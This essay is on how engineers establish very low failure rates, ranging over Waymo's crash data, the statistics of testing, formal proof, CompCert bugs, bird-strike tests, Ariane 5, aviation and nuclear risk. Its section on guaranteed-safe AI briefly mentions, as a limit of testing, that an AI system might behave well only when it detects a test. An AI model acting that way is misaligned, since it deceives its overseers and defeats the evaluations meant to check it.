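The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026, in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) gives just over 220 million up to the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. The evidence on injuries is strong. On 24 September 2026, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. Its figures imply about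 3 of these serious crashes, where the human rate predicts about 58. Chance alone could not plausibly produce that gap, and even allowing for good luck, the true rate would be no more than about 15% of the human rate.

The more serious doubts concern the comparison. Waymo compiled it, but used crash reports that it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. The company raised the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, which it assumed were 32% of the total. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. The count of 3 serious crashes could be too low, because it depends on police reports and a case is recorded as "unknown" until its report arrives. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, warns against comparing driving in easy conditions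 with averages that include hard ones. Waymo weights the human rate by the districts where its cars drive, but lacks the data to weight it by time of day. The message also points out that a good overall rate can hide a transfer of risk from some people to others. Waymo's separate figures for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, all at least 82% lower, partly address that concern.

Waymo says that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category. Its 271 million miles are close to the 275 million that a 2016 calculation required, but that figure applies only to a record without a single death. One death would raise it to about 435 million. The figure also rests on a national rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. As evidence on deaths, Waymo points to simulations of past fatal crashes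 in Chandler, Arizona. In these, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations cannot reveal kinds of fatal crash that only the software would cause.

The mileage also did not show in advance that the cars were safe, because they drove most of those miles while carrying the public. Waymo describes the results as a check after the event and bases each release on a separate safety case.

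### Trials that count for less

All these calculations assume that each trial adds new evidence about the same system. Trials that succeed or fail together add much less. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, a tester learns nothing more by repeating one test 3,000 times. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 groups of 100, and every trial in a group must have the same result, they provide only as much evidence as 30 trials. The 95% bound on the failure rate is then about one in 10 instead of one in 1,000. Trials also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that flight-control failures are most likely to endanger an aircraft at take-off and landing, so thousands of hours of level flight would provide little evidence about them.

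Changing the system raises a different problem, because a record of successful tests applies to the version that was tested. Most reliability growth models are based on the assumption that repairs succeed, or at least that the bad ones average out. Littlewood and Strigini think this is unacceptable for safety-critical software, since there is no limit to how much harm one bad repair can do. The cautious course is to restart the count of successful tests after every change. An assessor with good reason to think a change harmless can keep some credit for the earlier tests, but the amount then depends on that reason, not on the tests.

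Waymo pools the miles of all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. The pooled miles are reasonable evidence of whether the service as a whole has reduced injuries, but weaker evidence about next month's release. Human drivers would be expected to have nearly 200 injury crashes in 50 million miles, so a single quarter's driving is enough to detect a large difference in injuries. A claim about deaths would need at least 275 million miles on one version. That is over a year of driving at the recent pace, and the company is unlikely to go that long without changing its software.

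### Faster tests and fallible judges

What testers can show about software depends on the system and on how much testing they can do. A nuclear protection system may in principle consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control needs a vast network of interacting programs. In their 2011 retrospect, Littlewood and Strigini call the idea of one limit for all systems "absurd". They reject many readers' interpretation that the 1993 papers set a fixed limit, often given as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody could justify a claim about software.

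Butler and Finelli had noticed that a system which seldom has to act is much easier to test, provided that testers can run its inputs quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing that a system meets their flight target takes over a million years if it receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. By 2011, faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, and showing this requires 3 billion tests without a failure. If each simulated demand took one second, 1,000 computers could finish in 35 days.

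According to Littlewood and Strigini, the doubt then moves from the number of tests to the equipment that runs them and to the *test oracle*, the person or program that decides whether each result was correct. If an oracle misses half of all failures at random, testers can compensate by running twice as many tests. An oracle that always misses one type of failure is far worse. This can easily happen if the people who wrote it misread the specification in the same way as the people who wrote the program. The program would then pass every test affected by that mistake, however many were run.

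Suppose there is a 10% chance that a program has a fault which makes it fail once in 1,000 demands, and a 1% chance that the oracle cannot recognise that failure. Suppose also that these two chances are independent. Unlimited clean testing eliminates the cases in which the oracle would have noticed. It leaves the faulty program with the blind oracle, at a probability of

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011.

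The chance of failure on the next real demand is a thousandth of that, or about one in 900,000. This is more than 1,000 times the rate the reactor's designers had to meet, and another billion tests with the same oracle would not reduce the chance of failure.

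## Evidence that a design has no faults

Standards for safety-critical software mostly prescribe ways to avoid faults. But the requirement for the whole system is usually a failure rate, often one too low to demonstrate by testing.

Rushby (2013), in *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software*, uses the guidelines for aircraft software to illustrate the mismatch. The guidelines set 65 objectives for software that must fail less than once in 10 million hours, and 66 for software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. The stricter level also demands more independent checking, but one extra objective can hardly make software 100 times as reliable. Rushby thinks the extra work mainly makes people more confident that the software is correct. If so, engineers still need a way to turn that confidence into a prediction about failures.

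### A low failure rate or no faults

*Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions. On the *statistical* position, only realistic testing or use can support a claim about software, and the claim concerns its failure rate. On the *perfectionist* position, engineers should look for convincing signs that the software contains no faults. "Perfect" covers only the failures in question, so a reactor's shutdown program that always shuts the reactor down when it should is perfect even if it misspells messages on the operator's screen.

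Most of the industry is implicitly perfectionist. In Bertolino and Strigini's experience, people who approve life-critical software see another round of checking as a way to raise the chance that no dangerous fault remains, rather than to lower a failure rate.

The two positions meet in one formula. A program is either perfect, with probability Pperf, or faulty. A perfect program survives any number of uses, and a faulty one may survive T uses by luck. Adding the two cases gives

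P(survive T uses) = Pperf + (1 − Pperf) × P(no failure in T uses, if faulty).

The second term cannot be negative, so the chance of survival is at least Pperf, however large T is. Someone who takes the statistical position usually sets Pperf to zero. A program with failure rate p then survives T uses with probability (1 − p)^T, which falls towards zero as T grows. Bertolino and Strigini calculate this probability for three systems over their whole lives, and the last column adds the formula's result for a Pperf of 0.9.

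| System | Uses in its lifetime | Survival at a failure rate of 10⁻³ | At 10⁻⁷ | At 10⁻⁹ | If Pperf is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of one nuclear plant | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | at least 90% |
| Flight-critical system in an airliner type | 3.6 million | about 0 | 69.8% | 99.6% | at least 90% |
| Critical system in a car model | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% | at least 90% |

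The airliner figures are based on 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years. American regulators want catastrophic failures to be "not anticipated to occur" in the lifetime of all aircraft of a type. If that means a chance below 10%, a failure rate of one in 10 million flights is too high. The rate would have to be about 3 in 100 million, and by the 3/p rule testers would need about 100 million failure-free flights to show it, which is 28 times as many as the fleet will ever make. For the nuclear plant, a few thousand tests are enough, so no argument for perfection is needed.

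Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a claim of perfection also carries over to a new environment more easily than a claim about failure rate. A failure rate depends on how often each kind of demand occurs, so it can change when a system is used somewhere new. A program without faults stays free of them as long as the range of demands and the correct responses to them are the same.

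### What tests add to a chance of perfection

A program that is 90% likely to be perfect could still be very bad if it isn't. The Space Shuttle's developers built its software to a very high standard but delivered it with a bug that disrupted more than 1% of start-ups. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to make the mission fail. Bertolino and Strigini therefore want realistic tests even from people who are confident that a program is perfect, because a single test can expose a fault of that kind.

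The chance that a program fails on its next use is the probability that it is faulty multiplied by the failure rate of a faulty version. Rushby uses this to suggest a way to reduce the testing of nuclear protection systems. Assessors who need a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands have traditionally assumed that the software is faulty and relied on about 30,000 tests. If they could justify even a 90% probability that it has no faults, they would only need to show that a faulty version fails at most once in 1,000 demands, which takes about 3,000 tests.

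Successful tests also raise the probability that a program is perfect. Suppose that a program has a 90% chance of being perfect and otherwise fails on one flight in 100. The risk on the next flight is then one in 1,000, which is far too high for an airliner. A faulty program would get through 500 test flights less than 1% of the time, so after 500 successes the chance that the program is faulty drops to about one in 1,400. The risk on the next flight drops to about one in 140,000.

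This calculation requires the failure rate the program would have if it were faulty, which nobody knows. Experts are poorly placed to estimate it. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do. But a software assessor sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

Their solution is to find the failure rate that makes the prediction worst, and to use that. Suppose that a program with a prior Pperf of 0.9 has got through n uses, and someone wants to know its chance of getting through n more. If a faulty version would fail often, the first n uses would almost certainly have exposed it. If it would fail very rarely, it will probably get through the next n as well. The dangerous rates lie between these. Writing y for the chance that a faulty program survives n uses,

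P(next n succeed, given that the first n did) = (0.9 + 0.1y²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1y).

This is smallest when y = √0.9 ÷ (1 + √0.9), or about 0.487, where it equals 2√0.9 ÷ (1 + √0.9), or about 97.4%. The table shows the result for 1,000 past and 1,000 future uses.

| If the program is faulty, it fails once in | Chance that the next 1,000 uses succeed |
|---|---|
| 100 uses | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 uses | 97.5% |
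| 1,390 uses (the worst case) | 97.4% |
| 10,000 uses | 99.1% |
| 100,000 uses | 99.9% |

Strigini and Povyakalo prove that an assessor who spreads her belief over many possible failure rates can't get a result below this minimum. So a 90% prior and n successes justify at least about 97.4% confidence that the next n uses will succeed, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version. With a 50% prior, the minimum is 82.8%. The minimum drops as the forecast gets longer. With the 90% prior, it is about 92.7% for the next 10n uses, and over an unlimited future it falls to the original 90%.

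A prior that looks pessimistic can't replace the worst-case search, because it can still make failure seem far too unlikely. If an assessor considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely for a faulty program, she expects such a program to fail half the time. It would hardly ever survive 1,000 uses, so 1,000 successes almost rule out a fault. She would put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 uses at about one in 18,000, while the worst case is one in 38.

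A single relevant failure invalidates the whole argument, because it shows that the program has a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage. When a supposedly faultless product fails, its makers normally withdraw and repair it, and the repaired version needs a new argument.

### A simple backup for a complicated system

The protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two parts, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system uses fixed wiring and does much less. It is simple enough that someone might reasonably claim it has no design faults.

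*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine the two claims. The complicated part is channel A, which has failure rate pA, and the simple part is channel B, which has probability pB of being imperfect.

1. The whole system fails on a demand only if both channels fail. If B is perfect, that cannot happen.
2. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
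3. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does.
4. Once we know A's failure rate, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system's failure rate is at most pA × pB.

The last step doesn't work for two ordinary channels with known failure rates, because these, like separately written programs, tend to fail on the same difficult demands. Whether a channel is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so difficult demands don't link the channels in the same way.

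The bound still assumes that the assessors know pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what the system was for, which would count against B as well. Littlewood and Rushby put such shared doubts into a separate term C, the probability of a mistake that affects both channels. They cautiously assume that the system is then certain to fail. With the values they consider plausible for a well-made system, the bound is roughly

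C + pA × pB = 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵,

or one failure in 50,000 demands. C makes up half of it. If both channels improved so much that pA and pB were one in 10,000, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly over 10⁻⁵. That value of C matches a limit in British nuclear guidance on claims about shared faults. It reflects how much doubt assessors think they should always keep, and nobody measured it.

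The arrangement also has a cost. Since either channel can shut the reactor down, a second channel adds a second source of needless shutdowns.

### Where a high probability could come from

So far the 0.9 has been an assumption. Bertolino and Strigini suggest two situations in which it would be plausible. In the first, the program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines that people have checked very carefully. In the second, the claim covers only one kind of failure, which a formal proof excludes.

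A developer's track record could be used to estimate the chance that a new program is free of faults. If the developer's last eight programs were all free of faults, the rule for a method with n successes out of n gives a similar new one a 9 in 10 chance of being so too. But no amount of use can establish that the eight were free of faults. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore rely on a weaker claim, that long and trouble-free use can show that a program's failure rate is zero or very close to it. Over a limited period of future use, the difference hardly matters. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the two-channel argument to a backup that is "quasi-perfect" in this sense.

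Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, separates two easily confused meanings of "probability of perfection". It can mean the share of programs from a given process that have no faults, or an assessor's confidence that one particular program has none. Statistics on that share would be a good basis for the assessor's confidence, but in 1998 Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting them, and in 2013 Strigini and Povyakalo still said such evidence was not widely available.

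Aviation comes closest to having a record, but that record can be explained in more than one way. Rushby wrote in 2013 that no aircraft had crashed because of its software, over enough hours to support a failure rate below one in 10 million. The certification process may deliver software with less than a one in 10 million chance of being imperfect. Or it may achieve only one in 10,000, while the extensive flight testing, for which nobody claims credit, ensures that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 hours. Multiplied together, those two figures also give one in 10 million. Rushby says he does not know which explanation is true, though it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to do less flight testing.

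Littlewood and Rushby find probabilities of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple channel with thorough analysis, but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. Bertolino and Strigini think that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to justify except for extremely simple programs. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes experiments to test whether confidence in fault-freeness leads to sound predictions of failure-free operation. Until such results exist, Bertolino and Strigini's more cautious view seems right, and a stated Pperf of 0.99 mostly reflects how confident somebody feels.

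### What a proof covers

Formal proof is the strongest evidence engineers have that a design has no faults. A hypothetical shutdown program, for example, reads a temperature and must act when it exceeds 350 degrees. If the sensor can give 65,536 different readings, a tester can try them all. If the program also uses the previous three readings, there are about 18 billion billion combinations, and a computer that tried a million a second would need over 500,000 years. A proof can cover every combination because its reasoning about the program's steps applies to any readings. A separate program, called a proof checker, can then confirm that each step of the reasoning is valid.

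The resulting theorem is conditional. If the machine carries out each instruction as the mathematical model describes, and the inputs are of the kind assumed, the output will meet the specification. The theorem stays true even if 350 degrees was the wrong limit, or if the sensor has stuck at 300 while the reactor overheats. Bertolino and Strigini cite James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* that a proof concerns abstract objects. It can show that a program's text satisfies a formal statement, but not that a physical computer running the program will do what its users need.

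Formal proof shares this limit with every other engineering calculation. A stress calculation for a bridge also describes an idealised structure, and engineers find it useful because they have reason to think the real bridge is similar. Rushby distinguishes doubts about the logic, which machine checking can almost eliminate, from doubts about whether the models and requirements describe the world. He reports that every aircraft incident due to software up to that time began with flawed requirements rather than with a program that failed to meet them.

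One such incident happened on 8 February 2005, when two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London ran out of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel between the tanks, and the healthier one was supposed to take charge. The one the system picked had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device could detect low fuel levels, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health. This idea was in the requirements of several components, so a proof that each component met its requirements would not have helped.

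An example with invented numbers shows how this limits Pperf. Suppose an assessor is 99.9% sure that a proof is valid, 95% sure that the specification captures what safety requires and 97% sure that the assumptions about hardware and inputs hold. If the three conditions are independent, she can be about 92.1% sure of perfection. Removing the doubt about the proof would raise this to 92.2%, but removing the doubt about the specification would raise it to 96.9%.

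### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have looked for faults in software that came with proofs, and they found them mostly in the parts the proofs did not cover. One program they examined was CompCert, a verified compiler. A compiler translates a program from the language programmers write in into instructions for a processor, so a compiler error can produce instructions that lack the properties someone proved about the original program.

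A group at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten other C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs, treating the majority output as correct. This method would miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the group never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. Over three years they reported 325 bugs and found some in every compiler.

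CompCert had bugs too. Six made it translate programs wrongly, and all six were in its front end, an early stage of translation that the proof did not cover. One of them produced code that gave 0 instead of 1. Two other bugs came from the proof's model of the processor, which left out a limit on the size of numbers inside instructions. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject oversized numbers, and it did.

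In the middle stages, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, the group found bugs in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong translation. CompCert's main developer had meanwhile extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to the group's reports. These results are good evidence that proof removes faults from the code it covers, especially because the group had tuned Csmith to look for errors in the middle stages.

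*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned incorrect results. Faria (2017) quotes their account in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. The bugs were in the specifications, the layer of code that connects a verified program to the operating system, and the tools used alongside it. The researchers found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although they searched for more than eight months. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes, adds that a specification can guarantee too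 much or too little. For example, if it doesn't cover whether a request may take effect twice, a program can carry out the request twice and still meet the specification.

Fonseca and colleagues contrast the clean protocols with the protocol bugs recorded in unverified systems. Jones (2017), in a reply under the same title as Faria's message, objects that the comparison should be with systems on which developers had spent the same resources using other methods. He is right that the study can't show whether proof is worth the resources it takes, but it does show where an assessor should look for the remaining faults in a verified system. A few weeks of testing at those boundaries may raise Pperf more than further work on the proof.

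### Guarantees for AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to artificial intelligence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They doubted that testing would be enough, because opponents may find dangerous inputs that testers missed, and a system might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

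One example was a machine that makes DNA to order. The proof would show that the risk of a harmful product stays below a set limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had also proposed that such machines should work only with a proof of safety.

Critics replied that biology is nowhere near able to supply the world model. To predict whether a new virus will harm people, a model would have to represent the virus, the human body and their interaction over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Existing successes with proof are much narrower. A computer helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, and engineers had checked that computer's design for every legal input, but they did not prove that the rover would land. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars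 mission fails, and proof about the software does not reduce the rest. Somebody must also establish that the machine being used matches the one in the proof, and a person who uses a chatbot over the internet has no way to do that.

Hatfield-Dodds supports formal methods and maintains a widely used testing tool, but he raised related objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Modern AI systems have billions of numerical parameters, and he said that even a small model was far too large for verification tools. Treating the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact simplifies the task, but then the conclusions do not apply to the real system. He also argued that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

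Defenders of the programme answer that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because designers can build systems in a form that makes proof easier, and that physics and each branch of engineering already have well-tested formal models. This answer is fair for a motor controller or a chip, but much weaker for harm to a human body, because the science needed for such models is missing.

Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, proposes a version that avoids the objection about parameters. He would deploy ordinary programs instead of the most powerful neural networks. People would write a specification, and an AI system would write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Nobody would have to trust the AI system or read its work, since a checker of about 300 lines can verify the proof. Tegmark reports that AI's success rate at writing proofs for programs supplied by people rose from 68% to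 96% in a year. When AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded in 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny.

These are an advocate's figures for his own group's work, but they indicate quick progress on what used to be the laborious part. The failures are also less worrying than they look, because the checker rejects bad proofs and so the user knows when an attempt has failed. But if the specification omits something important, the checker will accept, without warning, a program that meets it, and writing proofs faster only means that people get such a program sooner.

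Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified tools too, but denies that they can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit programs at the tasks it does best, so people will go on deploying it. He also thinks a tool won't remain just a tool for long, because someone can ask it which action a robot should take next, send the answer to the robot and repeat this in a loop. Every answer may meet the tool's specification even if nobody wrote a specification for the robot.

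## Whether the test resembles real use

A proof covers only the conditions its specification describes, and tests have a similar limit. Every test substitutes for something that is too dangerous, too rare or too slow to wait for. The conditions of a *representative* test match real use in every respect that affects the result, but testers have to know which respects those are.

Any real situation has endlessly many features, and testers can reproduce only some of them. As the sociologist John Downer explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019), they choose with the help of a theory about what matters, and it may be the same theory that they want to test. Philosophers call this the "problem of relevance". At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, engineers built flood defences for the largest tsunami they thought possible, which depended on the largest earthquake they thought possible off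 that coast. Regulators then checked the defences with models that assumed the same earthquake. The check could not have exposed the mistake, and in 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the defences. (Downer allows that seismologists may have known better by then, so the operator had some chance to find out.)

Another of his examples is a soil bacterium that a German company altered in the 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol. According to the researcher Elaine Ingham, the US Environmental Protection Agency first tested it in sterile soil. When her group in Oregon put it into living soil, the wheat growing there died within two weeks. Ingham later withdrew a claim that the agency had approved field trials, and scientists still dispute how great the danger was. Still, although sterile soil is a sensible choice for testing a chemical, it was clearly a weak test of this bacterium, which did its damage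 by interacting with soil organisms that the testers had removed.

### Firing chickens into jet engines

Jet engines sometimes suck in birds, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, requires a new engine to pass bird-strike tests. As *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) describes, engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand and run it at maximum climbing power. They then fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon at 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed at take-off and landing.

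| Birds fired | What the engine must do |
|---|---|
| One of 4 pounds (8 pounds for very large engines) | Not catch fire, break up or throw fragments through its casing, and still shut down on command |
| Eight of 1.5 pounds, in quick succession | Lose no more than 25% of its power, and keep running for five minutes |
| Sixteen of 3 ounces, in quick succession | The same |

The number and weight of the birds vary with the engine. Pratt & Whitney tested its large PW4084 with an 8-pound turkey and four 2.5-pound ducks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Making Sure Engines Win in Aerial Battles With Birds*.

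Critics dispute almost every choice in the procedure. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, because frozen ones may contain lumps of ice, but it specifies their weight and not their species. Chickens are cheap, but jet engines seldom hit them in flight. After a cormorant damaged an airliner in 2004, the airline said that cormorants are meatier and bonier than other birds. Engineers agree that small differences in a bird's density can change how much of it each blade cuts. The tests also use few birds compared with a flock. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, and no test fires several large birds together, although geese fly in flocks.

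The pilots' association also objects to the test speed of 200 knots, since aircraft may fly at 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would make the test easier, because a bird at 200 knots is more likely to put the greatest stress on the weakest part of the blade. The pilots call this an unproven assumption. Downer thinks both sides ultimately rely on assumptions that nobody has tested or could test.

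In January 2009 an airliner came down in the Hudson River after geese disabled both its engines. The investigators questioned the practice of running the fan at full speed during bird-strike tests. A slower fan can be worse, because a fast one throws much of the bird outwards, away from the engine's core. In 2023 the FAA added a test at lower fan speeds. People could have tested the assumption that full speed was the harshest condition before the accident, but they did so only after it.

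The FAA also uses its theory of bird strikes to decide which results count. In a later version of his essay, Downer reports that if an engine fails because two birds hit the same blade, the FAA may judge the result "unrepresentative" and have the test repeated. It may do the same if the engine passes but the birds miss the intended points. Both rules are reasonable for comparing engines under the same conditions, but two birds can hit the same blade in real use.

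Passing the test also provides little evidence about the whole aircraft. A twin-engine airliner can fly on one engine, but a flock of geese can hit both at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that calculations about such backups predict real behaviour imperfectly.

### Ariane 5

Testers sometimes leave out a condition that everyone knows matters. The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 with guidance software from Ariane 4, which had worked well for years. The part of that software that aligned the instruments before launch kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown. It served no purpose in flight on Ariane 5.

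The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. The programmers had protected some conversions against larger numbers but not this one, because on Ariane 4's flight path the number stayed well below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast. About 37 seconds into the flight, the number exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer treated an error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke apart.

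An inquiry led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions found that nobody had tested the guidance unit with Ariane 5's flight path. When investigators simulated that path after the accident, they reproduced the failure. The condition that triggered it was in the flight plan, so a fairly cheap test would have revealed the problem before launch.

### The aviation paradox

Airliners, by contrast, seem to be more reliable than any test could show. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer explains why very high reliability is hard to predict. To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand everything likely to go wrong in 10,000 hours. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they have to foresee events ten times as rare. For one failure in a billion hours, almost any oversight in their tests or models could make the prediction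 wrong.

Yet the predictions have come true. Downer writes that technical failures now cause so few accidents that an airliner's critical systems must average more than a billion hours between catastrophic failures. In his review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, he notes that airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be over 7,000 a year. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer uses the term "aviation paradox" for the mismatch between what engineers could know and what they achieved.

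His solution is that the knowledge came mostly from service experience, in roughly this way:

1. Engineers calculate and test what they can. This produces a fairly reliable aircraft with some flaws that nobody knows about.
2. Airlines fly large fleets of nearly identical aircraft, so the flaws come to light. A flaw that causes an accident once in 10 million hours would take over 3,000 years to appear in a single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year. In a fleet of 5,000 it would take about eight months.
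3. Investigators study every accident and close call, and manufacturers correct the flaw in the whole fleet. This only works if companies are willing to accept that they were at fault.
4. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, and often give up attractive new materials and layouts. The next model therefore starts with most of its ancestor's flaws already corrected.

After several decades of this, a prediction for the next model is likely to be right. People credit the official calculations, although much of the knowledge came from the accident record.

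An accident in Hawaii shows how the third step works. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) describes how Boeing had divided the 737's skin into 10-inch-square panels, with straps between them to stop cracks from spreading. If the skin tore, a single panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out safely, and the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. On 28 April 1988, 18 feet of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines 737 at 24,000 feet, killing a flight attendant. Salt water had seeped between badly bonded aluminium sheets, which had corroded and cracked in a way nobody had tested.

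Downer calls this an "epistemic accident", an accident caused by a reasonable but false belief. Such accidents can happen again until someone corrects the belief, so investigators can learn a lot from them. He contrasts them with the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents", in which trivial faults happen to combine, as when stuck valves and a hidden warning light led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Investigators learn less from these, because the same combination is unlikely to recur and they already knew that valves stick.

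This history is plausible but hard to test, because engineering analysis improved over the same decades. Rushby's alternative, that certification produces almost faultless software, also fits the record. And some large changes went well from the start. The 777 was Boeing's first airliner with electronic flight controls, which is hard to call a "small change", yet it entered service in 1995 and did not have a fatal crash until 2013.

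Boeing's next new airliner, the 787, gives Downer better support. It used large lithium-ion batteries, which had no service record in airliners, and Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two did so in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours.

Engineers also can't learn from an accident until it has happened. In Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*, a reviewer asks whether designers can make an entirely new technology safe without the series of catastrophes that taught explosives makers and steamship operators.

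### Why reactors are different

Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, argue that nuclear engineers cannot learn as aircraft manufacturers did. Their main example is the AP1000, a reactor made by the American company Westinghouse. According to its regulatory filings, its core should melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation, and a large release of radioactivity should happen about once in 27 million years. At that rate, even if all of the world's roughly 440 reactors were AP1000s, there would be one meltdown every 5,000 years or more on average. But each design has few copies, and regulators want the estimated meltdown rate before the first one runs.

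Engineers therefore have to work out the rate from tests of components and models of how those components interact. The models must cover decades of corrosion, earthquakes and human behaviour, and a small mistake in any of them could outweigh the predicted risk.

A new safety feature can improve a design but make it harder to know how safe the design is. Older reactors depend on electric pumps for emergency cooling, and at Fukushima the floods cut off the power. The AP1000 has a water tank in the roof instead. In an emergency, valves open and water runs down over the hot steel vessel around the reactor. As it evaporates, it draws cool air in through openings in the outer building. The tank lasts about three days without electricity. This may well be safer, but the industry has decades of experience with pumps and very little with this arrangement.

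Downer and Ramana go further and argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable, because designers need the same knowledge that assessors lack. This is partly right, but a designer can make up for ignorance with a thicker wall or a bigger tank without being able to calculate the failure rate. Downer and Ramana come close to conceding this. They imagine a world in which thousands of identical reactors run long enough to prove the predictions right, and say the experts would still have been wrong to claim that they knew. In the terms used here, those reactors would be adequate in fact but not knowably so in advance.

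The nuclear accident record so far is much worse than the industry's predictions. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares the two using Bayesian methods and concludes that the accidents rule out the industry's analyses with very high confidence, even if safety standards varied between periods and regions. *Is Nuclear Power Safe?* (Collins, 2022) uses a simpler method, counting core meltdowns, and gets a rate above one in 10,000 reactor-years, over 100 times what designers claim for new reactors. Defenders can answer that the reactors that melted were older designs, but if that makes their accidents irrelevant to a new design, their trouble-free years are irrelevant too.

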